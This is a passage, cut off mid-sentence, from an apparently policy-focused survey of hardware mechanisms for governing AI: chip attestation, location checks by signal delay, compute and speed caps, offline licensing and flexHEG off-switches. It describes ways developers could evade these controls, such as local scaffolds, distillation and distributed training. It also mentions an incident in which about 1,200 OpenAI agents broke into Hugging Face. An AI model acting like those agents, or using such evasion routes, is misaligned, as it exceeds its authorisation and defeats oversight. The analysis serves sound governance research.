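A regulator could also stop guessing from power and memory and ask for proof of which software is running. This is the purpose of attestation. The H100 already has a key that Nvidia fuses into it, a check on its firmware and a signed report for the server's main processor to verify. A report that covered the model too would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer fuses a private key into the chip and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
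2. When the chip starts, it checks the manufacturer's signature on its firmware and will not load firmware that lacks one.
3. The chip calculates a fingerprint of its firmware and settings. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number computed from a file. Changing a single character of the file gives a different number, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one.
4. The main processor takes a fingerprint of the program that will run the model, and that program takes one of the model's weights as it loads them.
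5. The regulator sends a random number that it has never used before.
6. The processors sign their fingerprints together with this number, which proves that the report is new and not a copy of last month's.
7. The regulator checks the signatures and compares the fingerprints with those of software it has approved.

The program has to run in a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine designed so that even the owner's operating system cannot read or change it. Otherwise the owner could load the approved program, collect the report and then alter the program. Researchers have repeatedly broken into Intel's version, SGX, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt, and an owner with physical access to the machine has more ways to attack it.

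Even with better security, an approved program that can download more code, or run code that a model writes, would keep the same fingerprint whatever it did next. A regulator who approved an ordinary coding agent would know that the agent was running, but not which commands it was giving.

The alternative to trusted hardware is a zero-knowledge proof, a mathematical proof that a particular model produced a particular answer. The proof reveals nothing else about the model. Researchers have produced such proofs for small models, but Ansari writes that the extra computation is orders of magnitude too expensive for commercial use with the largest ones.

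### Many processors at once

Large models run on many chips at once, but older papers describe attestation as limited to one. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which came out of an August 2024 workshop, explains why. The H100 can encrypt its traffic with the main processor, but it has no comparable hardware for NVLink, the faster connection between GPUs, so somebody could read or change data moving between chips. Ansari's hardware survey repeated the single-chip limit in April 2026, based on an earlier report.

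By then Nvidia was advertising products without the limit. The company says that its Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, also protect data on NVLink, and that its 2026 system, Vera Rubin, extends the protection across a whole rack of 72 GPUs. These are the manufacturer's claims about protecting customers' secrets, and they do not show that the system would withstand an owner who wanted to deceive a regulator.

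A report on a large training run would have to combine data from many racks. But a limit on agents mainly concerns running models, which takes far fewer chips than training them. If Nvidia's description is accurate, a single rack could attest to everything one copy of a model is running on.

Ansari's survey of running models reviewed documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as of May 2026. None of them let customers of its AI service obtain a signed report that an answer came from a particular model in a trusted environment. Ansari expects such reports to become available in two or three years. The underlying technology already exists, so he blames the delay on the companies' choice of products.

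### Running only approved software

The most direct way to enforce a tool limit through hardware would be a chip that runs only approved bundles of model and scaffold. A developer would submit both to an authority, which would test them together. The authority might check that the scaffold shows each answer to a person and cannot run commands. It would then sign the bundle's fingerprints, and the chip would not run anything without a valid signature.

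Nobody has built this for AI models. The closest proposal is an essay from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. It describes a second processor, placed beside the AI chip in a sealed enclosure, that could check the data going in and out. Engineers call this design a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. The second processor could confirm that a model had passed a safety test, and developers could release models that run only on such hardware. The essay estimates that a convincing prototype would take three years and about $30 million, and industry would still have to turn it into a product. The essay focuses on the model and the chip and does not propose a list of approved scaffolds.

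Such a list would make it harder to disable an assistant's approval step. If that step were part of the signed bundle, removing it would change the fingerprint and the chip would stop running the assistant. A hospital could prove to an inspector that its diagnostic system always waited for a doctor's approval.

The scheme fails when the scaffold runs somewhere else. Suppose a data centre runs an approved chatbot that can only display text. A customer uses an ordinary laptop to run a loop like mini-SWE-agent, which carries out the commands the chatbot suggests for fixing a bug and reports each result in the next message. After fifty rounds the bug is fixed, and the customer has been using an agent. Every report from the data centre was true, because the approved model and scaffold were running the whole time.

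The laptop needs no AI chip for this, and commercial agents divide the work in a similar way. *KAIROS* (2026), a design for running agents with less power, notes that ordinary processors handle the coordination and tools while GPUs run the model. A rule that applies only to AI chips therefore does not cover the processors that carry out the agent's actions.

An authority could try to extend the rule to the customer's device by requiring the data centre to answer only phones and computers that prove they are running an approved app. This would stop the simplest programs, but others could operate the app by reading the screen and imitating a person's taps. The requirement would also cut off every business that builds its own software on top of a model, including many that only want to translate documents or sort email.

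Approved lists would burden even people who weren't trying to evade them. Any correction to the software changes its fingerprint, so developers would need a new signature for each update or permission to sign some updates themselves. Scientists use the same chips to simulate climate and molecules, so the authority would have to approve their programs too or exempt work that didn't look like AI. An exemption would give evaders a reason to disguise AI as a climate model.

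Attestation seems more useful if the limit is in the model itself. Suppose a regulator tested a system like Scientist AI and found that it worked badly as an agent even with a good scaffold. A signed report could then show that a data centre was running those exact weights, not a version retrained to act. A scaffold on a laptop would matter less, because the regulator would already have tested the model with a similar one. This still requires a capable model that stays passive when run in a loop, which hardware can't provide.

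### Locating a chip by signal delay

A chip can also help prove where it is. The method uses the same private key as attestation and relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes.

Light in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal took at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. It is probably much closer, since cables don't run in straight lines and the equipment along the way adds delays.

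The owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its answer, but can't make it seem closer. For example, Beijing is about 4,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Beijing needs at least 45 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore over fibre. If the answer comes in 5 milliseconds, the chip is not in Beijing. Radio and laser links are faster than fibre, so a careful regulator would assume the signal travels at the full speed of light. On that assumption, an answer within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

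A single server can only place the chip somewhere within a circle. With several servers, the chip must be in the area where their circles overlap, and O'Gara and colleagues describe more elaborate methods that still work when some of the servers are dishonest. Ansari's hardware survey quotes an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method could run as software on chips like the H100, so it is among the cheaper proposals.

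*Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* (Hoefer, 2025), an opinion piece against the proposed US Chip Security Act, objects that owners could falsify location signals or send them through other computers. This is a serious problem for a chip that simply reports its position or internet address, but much less so for one that must return a signed answer within a time limit, because sending the answer through another computer only delays it. To make the chip appear closer to the server than it is, the owner would have to extract its private key and use it on a computer near the server.

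Hoefer's other objection, that a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is doing, is harder to answer. A chip in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a firm with links to China. A government can use location to work out which country's laws apply to a chip and whether somebody has smuggled it abroad, but not where an agent running on it is acting. A check on OpenAI's chips in July 2026 would presumably have found them in their usual data centres while the agents were breaking into Hugging Face.

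## Caps on training compute and running speed

Enforcing a cap on computation requires knowing only how much arithmetic a chip has done, not where it is or what it is doing. Aguirre proposes that developers report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or runs faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, and that governments prohibit any that exceeds 10²⁷ FLOP or 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Developers would at first submit documented estimates every three months, and eventually each output would carry a signed record of the computation behind it. When he published these figures in March 2025, no existing system had reached the training cap.

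### What counts towards the total

Aguirre's accounting starts from a single output, such as a paragraph a model wrote. The output's compute causal graph contains every earlier computation that could have changed the output if its result had been different. This includes running the model, training it and preparing its data. If another AI system wrote some of the data, that system's computation counts too, and the chain continues backwards until it reaches a point where a person significantly changed the input. If it is unclear whether a computation counts, the developer must assume that it does.

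He defines three quantities from this graph:

- Training Compute is the total behind a neural network.
- Output Compute is the total behind one output, including the Training Compute of every network that contributed to it.
- The Inference Compute Rate is the computation needed for the next output, divided by the time since the last one.

The compute total for a fine-tuned model, which has been trained further for a particular purpose, includes the original model's entire total. Similarly, the total for a distilled model, or "student", includes that of the larger "teacher" whose outputs it learns from. Suppose the teacher's total was 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, generating the outputs took 10²⁵ and training the student took 10²⁴. The student's total is then about 5.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly more than the teacher's, even though the student is much smaller.

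Trial models that people look at and discard do not count. This exception is large, since Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) would close it by counting all the resources a developer uses on the way to the final system. The paper gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model whose widely quoted $6 million budget omits the cost of training R1, a stronger model that helped to teach it.

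Casper and colleagues are more lenient than Aguirre about free resources. They would exempt openly available models, partly because records of how these were made are often unreliable. Suppose a developer downloads a model that took 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and trains it for another 2 × 10²⁶. Casper and colleagues would count only the second figure, while Aguirre would count both and prohibit the result. The exemption seems reasonable for a reporting duty, but under a cap it would let one developer after another add training to the same model without limit. Casper and colleagues partly anticipate this. They suggest that regulators might still count a model the same developer had recently released, and might need special rules for open models already over a threshold.

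They also want a separate threshold for spending. Machine-written data is cheap but takes a lot of computation, so a developer could stay under a limit on FLOP by hiring more people to write data instead, which costs much more but needs no computation.

There are two common ways to estimate the total, and the European Commission (2025) covers both in its guidelines on general-purpose models. One starts from the hardware. If 100,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, they perform

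10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

Training compute can also be estimated from the size of the model and the amount of training data. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each token (one multiplication and one addition), and training takes about three times that, or 6 FLOP. Training a model with 400 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × 4 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

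Outsiders often have neither set of figures and must estimate training compute from test scores. When Epoch AI checked this method on models whose training compute was known, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An error that large could make a model trained with half the permitted compute appear to exceed the cap, so a regulator would need the developer's own records.

### Higher and lower limits

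The European Union's AI Act also uses 10²⁵ FLOP, but as a trigger for duties. Above that figure, the law presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" and poses a systemic risk. Its developer must then assess and reduce the risk and report serious incidents. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), companies can contest the presumption, and the guidelines for classifying a distilled model include the original model's computation, much as Aguirre does.

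*Training Compute Thresholds (2024)* notes that a recital of the Act also counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning toward the total. The paper questions including fine-tuning, because it usually adds little compute and later developers do it so often that remeasuring each time would be impractical.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a treaty between the United States, China and other countries that would prohibit training above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval and monitoring. Further training of existing models would be limited to 10²³ FLOP. Any cluster larger than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility.

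The 16-chip rule supports the training limits. At full speed, 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could not break the ban soon enough for it to be useful.

| Rule | Training | Speed or cluster size | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | None | Presumption of systemic risk, with extra duties |
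| US executive order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁰ operations per second, with fast connections | Reporting |
| Aguirre, lower level | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | Reporting |
| Aguirre, caps | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Prohibition |
| Scher and colleagues, lower level | 10²² FLOP | 16 H100s, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s | Approval of training, and declared sites for larger clusters |
| Scher and colleagues, ban | 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for existing models | None | Prohibition |

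The two bans differ so much because they have different aims. Aguirre's caps would allow the models of early 2025 but block a jump to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI roughly where it was, with a margin for better methods, and they accept that leading models in 2025 already exceeded their ceiling. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues also want to be able to halt development. Their paper, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), gives 10²⁵ FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling.

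Nobody has found a level of compute at which systems become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own numbers. Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶, because otherwise it would apply to more and more models. Epoch AI had found 33 models above 10²⁵ by mid-2025. A threshold has to rise over time if it is meant to single out the leading models, but it has to fall if it is meant to prevent a particular capability.

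### A million agents under the speed cap

An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so the speed cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s equals about 100,000 H100s. *Keep the Future Human* uses a conversion for Nvidia's newer B200 that implies only 10,000 chips, apparently because it assumes numbers with fewer bits. To account for such differences, Scher and colleagues' training limits use the actual number of operations or the 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A speed cap would need a similar rule.

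One copy of even a very large model uses a tiny part of this allowance. Many models use only some of their weights for each token, so the relevant number is the active parameters, the weights actually in use. A model with 10¹² active parameters that writes 50 tokens a second needs

2 × 10¹² × 50 = 10¹⁴ FLOP/s

This is a millionth of the cap, and 50 tokens a second is already far faster than anyone can read.

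The cap's scope depends on which computation a regulator adds together, and Aguirre's wording allows two answers. In an appendix, Aguirre writes that the Inference Compute Rate of a network running at a steady rate is roughly the speed of the whole cluster. The main text applies the limit to an AI system made of "connected neural networks and other software".

If the limit applies to clusters, it mainly affects popular services. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used roughly half of its 1.7 million H100-equivalents to serve users in 2025. Those chips could perform nearly 9 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s. OpenAI could comply by dividing its service among nine or more separate clusters without users noticing. Each cluster could still run up to a million agents, though somewhat fewer in practice because chips rarely reach their top speed. The roughly 16 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide by the third quarter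 of 2025 would be enough for 160 clusters of the maximum size.

Applying the limit to connected systems makes more sense. A million copies of a chatbot, each talking to a different person, would count as a million small systems, while a million agents working on one project would count as one large system and reach the cap. But this version is extremely permissive. If each of the 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on a model like the one above, together they used 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, which is about 0.1 per cent of the cap and an eighth of the reporting level. OpenAI's model would have to be about 800 times larger for the group to reach the cap.

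The same incident shows how hard it would be to decide which systems are connected. OpenAI believed the agents were 1,200 small, isolated systems, but in practice they formed one system. Agents can also influence each other through a shared file or a public website. Aguirre's rule that doubtful computations count would then combine agents whose operators have never heard of each other, and a regulator would have to decide how much contact makes them one system.

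The cap does not directly limit how fast a single agent works either. A smaller model with 10¹⁰ active parameters needs 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s to write 1,000 tokens a second. That is twenty times the large model's speed, using a fifth of the computation per second. A limit on FLOP/s mostly restricts the size of the model and the number of copies, so it is the wrong limit if the aim is to give people time to intervene.

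Human involvement does affect Aguirre's count in one place, because the chain of computation behind an output stops where a person significantly changes the input. An agent that works alone therefore keeps adding to its Output Compute, while in a conversation much of the earlier computation may no longer count. *Keep the Future Human* applies the 10²⁷ limit to the total computation behind any output, so in principle an agent could reach it by running unsupervised for long enough.

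In practice, a single agent would never use up an allowance of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A week's work at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s adds 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of what it takes to train one of the largest models. A million connected agents would use up the allowance in 58 days. This could be a useful limit on very large groups of agents that run without supervision, but only if somebody defines what counts as a "significant" human change. Otherwise, typing "continue" every few weeks might be enough to reset the count.

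### How close developers are to the training cap

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, half of Aguirre's cap. RAND Forecasting Initiative used the same figure in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), when it asked forecasters whether anyone would reach 10²⁷ FLOP by June 2027. Epoch AI also estimates that the run cost around $490 million and used 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity.

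Training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, the largest run would have doubled in size and reached the 10²⁷ cap about five months after Grok 4, but Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run in July 2026. Companies often don't disclose these figures, so one may already have passed the cap.

AI companies may also have found better uses for their chips. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, each earlier GPT model was roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ FLOP for its main training run if OpenAI had continued the pattern. OpenAI used less and still produced a better model, so a cap at 10²⁷ FLOP would not have prevented that improvement.

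The hardware for larger training runs is already arriving. Jaeho Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculates that the largest site of December 2025 could complete that many each month. At Epoch AI's estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4, the site could reach the cap in less than two and a half months. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to manage more than 225 runs a month by the end of 2027, enough to reach the cap in under a week. A regulator that relied on occasional inspections might arrive after the model was finished, which is one reason Aguirre wants chips to meter their own computation.

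Capable agents fall well below Aguirre's proposed cap on training compute. Epoch AI estimates that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model with which Anthropic launched Claude Code, was trained with 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 3 per cent of the cap. Its speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 15 per cent.

### Why a fixed cap loses force

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. If the computation needed falls by a factor r each year, the time until a tenth of it is enough is

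t = ln 10 / ln r

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of 3 for r, which gives 2.1 years. An r of 6 would give 1.3 years. Aguirre mentions a rate of 2.5 from image recognition, which gives 2.5 years, and concedes that a limit on computation would not be useful for very long if the most capable systems improved that fast.

His answer is that the responsible agency can lower the cap. To hold capability constant with r at 3, the agency would have to lower it from 10²⁷ to about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP over four years, close to the present European threshold. With r at 6, the cap would fall to 7.7 × 10²³, below even the threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that regulators run a broad set of capability tests and lower the limit whenever a model reaches a known score with less computation than before. This seems workable while progress is steady, but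 progress sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own, equal to about two years of ordinary progress.

Lowering the cap also does little about models that already exist. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of these models, so Scher and colleagues don't think it is feasible to stop people from using them, and would forbid only large amounts of further training. Aguirre's limit on outputs could in theory make it illegal to run an old model, but enforcing it would require finding the copies.

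A lower limit would also apply to more harmless work and to smaller machines. If efficiency improves threefold each year, the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 100 in about four years. A model that once needed 10²⁴ FLOP would then need 10²², which an undeclared group of 16 H100s can perform in a week. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods as well as computation. They accept this much more intrusive measure reluctantly, and write that without it ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. Aguirre's plan has no such restriction, so he can expect his caps to work for a time but not indefinitely.

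Distillation can weaken the cap in the same way, but much faster. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes (2025)* estimates that distillation and similar ways of reusing a model could give developers capabilities comparable to the original model's with about a tenth of the computation. Ansari describes how a company could exploit this by training a model above the legal threshold, never releasing it, and selling only a model distilled from it.

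Aguirre's accounting closes this loophole in principle by adding the teacher model's total computation to the student's. But the chips that train the student perform only the student's share, and an inspector can't tell from their work where the training data came from. The inspector would need records of the data. Even an honest developer may not have them if it bought the data from another company's model, and Casper and colleagues would let it estimate the computation from the market price.

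Longer reasoning raises capability without more training. Aguirre estimated that o3 used 10²¹ to 10²² FLOP on each puzzle, and OpenAI could have used 50,000 times the higher figure before matching the computation used to train Grok 4. The speed cap would hardly matter, since a system running at 10²⁰ FLOP/s can perform 10²² FLOP in 100 seconds. A limit on Output Compute at least covers this reasoning, which a limit on training does not, but at 10²⁷ FLOP it allows far more reasoning than anyone currently pays for.

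Developers could also spread a training run over distant sites, each too small to attract attention. Aguirre's total would include the compute from every site, because it all affects the final model, but regulators would first have to find the sites. He proposes closer checks on clusters of about 1,000 H100s or more. Reaching 10²⁷ FLOP in a year with clusters just below that size would take 32 of them at full speed, or 80 at 40 per cent of full speed.

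Nobody has shown that a leading model can be trained across distant sites. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights across continents. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a ten-thousandth of Aguirre's cap. One such project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results between sites only once every 38 minutes, so it could use much slower connections than ordinary training needs. Such a run would also lack the once-a-second rhythm across sites that might let a power meter identify a single large run. For now, the method threatens low caps like 10²⁴ FLOP more than it threatens Aguirre's.

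### How low a cap would have to go to stop agents

A government could try to prevent agents by setting the cap too low to train a model capable of being one. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, by the estimate Scher and colleagues use, which is 250 times less than Aguirre allows. An updated version of R1 fixed 30 per cent of a sample of software problems in the hundred-line loop. To exclude even that unreliable agent, the cap would have to be below R1's training compute. It would also exclude GPT-4, which took about five times as much compute as R1 and which Aguirre considers weak in autonomy.

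The ban at 10²⁴ FLOP is low enough to do this for new models, but it would leave existing agents running. The 16 H100s that anyone could keep outside a declared facility have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total. That is enough to hold a model with a trillion weights if each weight takes one byte, so a small company could run agents on such a model without monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their plan concentrates on training and that controls on running models would have to be more invasive.

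A cap also restricts large tools as well as large agents. Aguirre's tier RT-4 prohibits every model trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, so it would forbid a passive predictor trained with 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP but leave the other parts of his plan to deal with an agent trained with 5 × 10²⁶. This could be a problem for Scientist AI, which Bengio wants to be at least as smart as the agents it guards against. If it needed more computation than an equally capable agent, a cap would block it at a level of ability that agents could still reach. An agency could make an exception for it, as Scher and colleagues would for self-driving cars and medical technology, but the agency would then have to judge what the system does.

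Caps are more useful against a rapid rise to superintelligence, the danger Aguirre mainly intends them to prevent. They limit the scale of training and so the peak capability of new systems, at least until methods improve. If regulators could tell which systems are connected, regulators could also use caps to limit how many copies work together and how much computing power one project uses. But a developer can turn a tool into an agent without exceeding either cap, because adding a scaffold requires no further training and the agent can run far below the speed cap.

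## Operating licences and off-switches inside the chip

A legal cap on computation works only if somebody notices when a developer exceeds it. With an operating licence, the chip itself would stop after a permitted amount of work unless its owner got another signed licence from a licensing authority. Researchers call this offline licensing. The chip needs no internet connection, because the owner can receive the licence by email and carry it to the machine on a memory stick.

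### One licence cycle

A detailed account of the cycle comes from Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*. It goes roughly like this:

1. When the power comes on, the chip's allowance is zero. The chip generates a fresh random number, called a nonce.
2. The owner sends the nonce to the licensing authority.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence for that nonce and a set amount of work.
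4. The chip checks the authority's signature and confirms that the licence is for the right nonce. If both tests succeed, it adds the amount to its allowance.
5. Every operation reduces the allowance by one.
6. At zero, the chip stops working until the owner brings a new licence.

The authority stops a chip by declining to sign its next licence. It never has to send a stop signal, which might not reach a smuggled chip. Such a chip might sit in an unknown building, shielded from radio signals and cut off from the internet.

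The nonce prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. Suppose a million chips each contain 10,000 separate circuits that need licences (Petrie's design, described below), and each circuit gets two licences a day for five years. The authority would sign about 3.7 × 10¹³ licences. A 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10²⁵.

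*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) proposes a simpler version, which adds licences to existing chips through a firmware update. Each licence has a serial number, and the chip rejects any number that isn't higher than the last one it used. The chip has to store that last number where its owner cannot reset it. One option is to blow a microscopic fuse for each new licence. Each fuse can be blown only once, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. With 100 fuses and a working life of five years, each licence would have to last at least 18 days, so the authority could need more than two weeks to cut a chip off.

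Owners might also save up numbered licences in case the authority stopped issuing them. Petrie suggests that the authority could send more licences only after the chip sends a signed report that it has used its earlier ones.

### What a licence counts

Besides the licence, the scheme needs a usage meter and a way to restrict the chip when the allowance runs out. O'Gara and colleagues list quantities a meter could track, including arithmetic operations, energy, and data moving to memory or to other chips. Petrie's firmware design counts clock cycles, the regular ticks that time a chip's work. Every AI chip already keeps track of these cycles, and a chip with several clocks could compare the clocks to detect tampering. His example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. At 1.8 billion cycles a second, a typical speed for a modern AI chip, the licence would last about six and a half days.

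Clock cycles measure time rather than work, since a chip's clock usually keeps ticking while the chip waits for data. The difference matters for a compute cap. At an H100's full speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a one-day licence covers

10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

A training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size of Aguirre's cap, would need at least 11.6 million of these chip-days. A developer with 100,000 H100s would have to renew every chip's licence daily for 116 days, and the authority could refuse renewal on any of those days. If the chips ran at 40 per cent of full speed and the meter counted time, the run would need 29 million chip-days and take 289 days.

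The authority would therefore have many chances to stop a forbidden run, but it would also have to recognise one. That would be difficult because the cap applies to a whole model and each licence covers only one chip. The roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would do 11.6 million chip-days of work in about 14 hours, almost all of it permitted. A meter that counts only its own chip's operations can't show whether they went into one enormous model or many small ones.

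Agents are even harder to detect from these totals. A one-day licence for a single H100 covers enough computation for an agent to work continuously for ten days at 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the figure for a model with a trillion active parameters. At that rate, the 1,200 or so agents in the Hugging Face incident would have needed about 360 chip-days over the three days of the attack. The training run needs 32,000 times as much. An authority would have to shut down most other users before a shortage of licences affected such a group.

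The H100's existing counters would be the cheapest meter. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined owner, because engineers designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. They would better suit domestic regulation of companies that cooperate.

### From one check to ten thousand

RAND, an American research institute, proposed offline licensing in a 2024 report by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues. As Ansari describes the scheme, an unlicensed chip drops to 1 per cent of its computing performance. For large training runs, this is almost the same as stopping completely. An unlicensed H100 would perform 10¹³ FLOP/s, so 100,000 of them would need nearly 32 years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

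The slowdown might barely affect a small agent. A model with 10¹⁰ active parameters needs 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP for each token, so the slowed chip could still generate 500 tokens a second if arithmetic were the only limit. If the chip also cut its memory speed to 1 per cent, from about 3 terabytes a second to 30 gigabytes, the same model would generate about three tokens a second for a single user, because it has to read all its weights for each token (10 gigabytes at one byte per weight). The authority would have to consider agents when deciding what to slow down, because a limit designed for training might slow the wrong thing.

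Intel already sells something similar through Intel On Demand, a scheme in which customers buy licences that unlock extra functions in processors they own. This is good evidence that chips can check licences as part of an ordinary business, but weaker evidence that they could withstand a government or wealthy company that wanted to run them without permission.

A chip with a single security check gives an attacker only one thing to defeat. Petrie's 2025 design instead spreads about 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each with its own nonce, signature check and allowance. Each block also does a small but necessary job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops doing it when its allowance runs out, so an attacker gains almost nothing by defeating one block.

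Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use less than 400 million, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion in an H100. Chip designers routinely add circuits from other companies and could add these blocks in the same way, but placing thousands of them without slowing the chip could complicate the layout. A flaw in the blocks could also stop a chip whose owner had a valid licence.

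The design also multiplies the number of signatures. If 100,000 chips each contain 10,000 blocks, one renewal takes a billion signatures. Over a day, that is about 11,600 a second, which is a lot but not impossible for a group of ordinary servers. Each chip also has to send out its nonces. Petrie estimates the message at about 10 kilobytes, though 10,000 nonces of 128 bits would come to 160 kilobytes. Either size is small, but a data centre that stays off the internet for security may object to any regular outgoing message because it could contain stolen data.

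### A second processor in a sealed box

FlexHEG moves the check outside the AI chip, to a second processor in a sealed enclosure. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) place this "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and the outside world, so that it can block or encrypt data as well as read it. If somebody breaks into the enclosure, the guarantee processor wipes its secret keys and permanently disables the AI chip.

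Besides enforcing an operating licence, the guarantee processor could limit the total computation or the amount of data in a training run.

This design could add up the computation behind one model across many chips, which a meter on a single chip could not do. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) note that each chip in a large job, viewed alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. They propose an interlock, a component on the chip's main data path, that lets the guarantee processors track how data moves between chips. The processors could then keep a joint total without counting the same work twice.

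Petrie and Aarne describe four ways to check a rule that is more complicated than a total:

- The system records every operation, and auditors read the logs.
- Software scans the developer's code and the chip's activity and tries to classify the job.
- The developer declares the steps of the calculation in advance, and the guarantee processor checks that the chip follows them.
- The developer builds the model with approved programming tools that refuse forbidden jobs.

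Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting everything an H100 sends to other GPUs over NVLink would take computation equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's own capacity, and encrypting all its memory traffic would take about 11 per cent. Dedicated circuits could do this work without using the AI chip's computing capacity, but they would take up space and use power. Ideally, the guarantee processor would also be fast enough to spot-check a Blackwell chip by repeating the work of one of its 192 computing units. Ansari points out that nobody has published an estimate of how much the whole arrangement would slow an AI chip down.

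The guarantee processor's rules are software, so authorised parties can change them. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a chip could stop working unless it received an update about every three months, and that it would accept only updates signed by enough of a fixed group of parties. Regulators could then respond to new risks without waiting for a new generation of chips.

It would also let them impose much harsher rules on people who had already bought the hardware. To protect against such abuse, owners could have a permanent right to return to a basic set of rules, perhaps only a limit on cluster size. That seems sensible, but it would undermine a rule about agents. Agents need only a small cluster, so an owner who disliked the rule could return to the basic set and run them anyway.

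The full design requires new chips, but some versions could work with existing ones. A guarantee processor could plug into a spare slot in a server or replace the module that manages the server. Nvidia lets other companies' devices read a GPU's memory directly, but its system for protecting customers' secrets currently blocks this. Nvidia might have to change that system.

Petrie and Aarne are more hopeful about replacing the network card. Amazon already uses its own network cards as a security boundary between customers. The card is on the main route between servers, so it is well placed to monitor a training run that spans thousands of chips. But GPUs in the same rack can exchange data over NVLink without going through the card. When a rack runs a single copy of a model, the traffic through the card would mostly be questions and answers.

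New firmware for processors already on the chip would be faster still. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain between 10 and 40 small control processors, and some can access everything in the GPU. Nvidia would have to write or at least sign the new firmware, and outside auditors would find it harder to inspect than a separate processor with a published design.

### Permission that depends on a proof

All these designs rely on signatures. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed provably compliant hardware, which would instead run a program only if it came with a mathematical proof that the program met a stated specification. Finding such a proof can be extremely hard, but checking it is routine, because a short program can confirm that each step follows from earlier ones. The proof could therefore come from an untrusted source, including another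 AI system.

A neural network is a finite calculation, so it is possible to prove things about it. Take a toy network with two inputs, x and y, each between 0 and 1, that calculates

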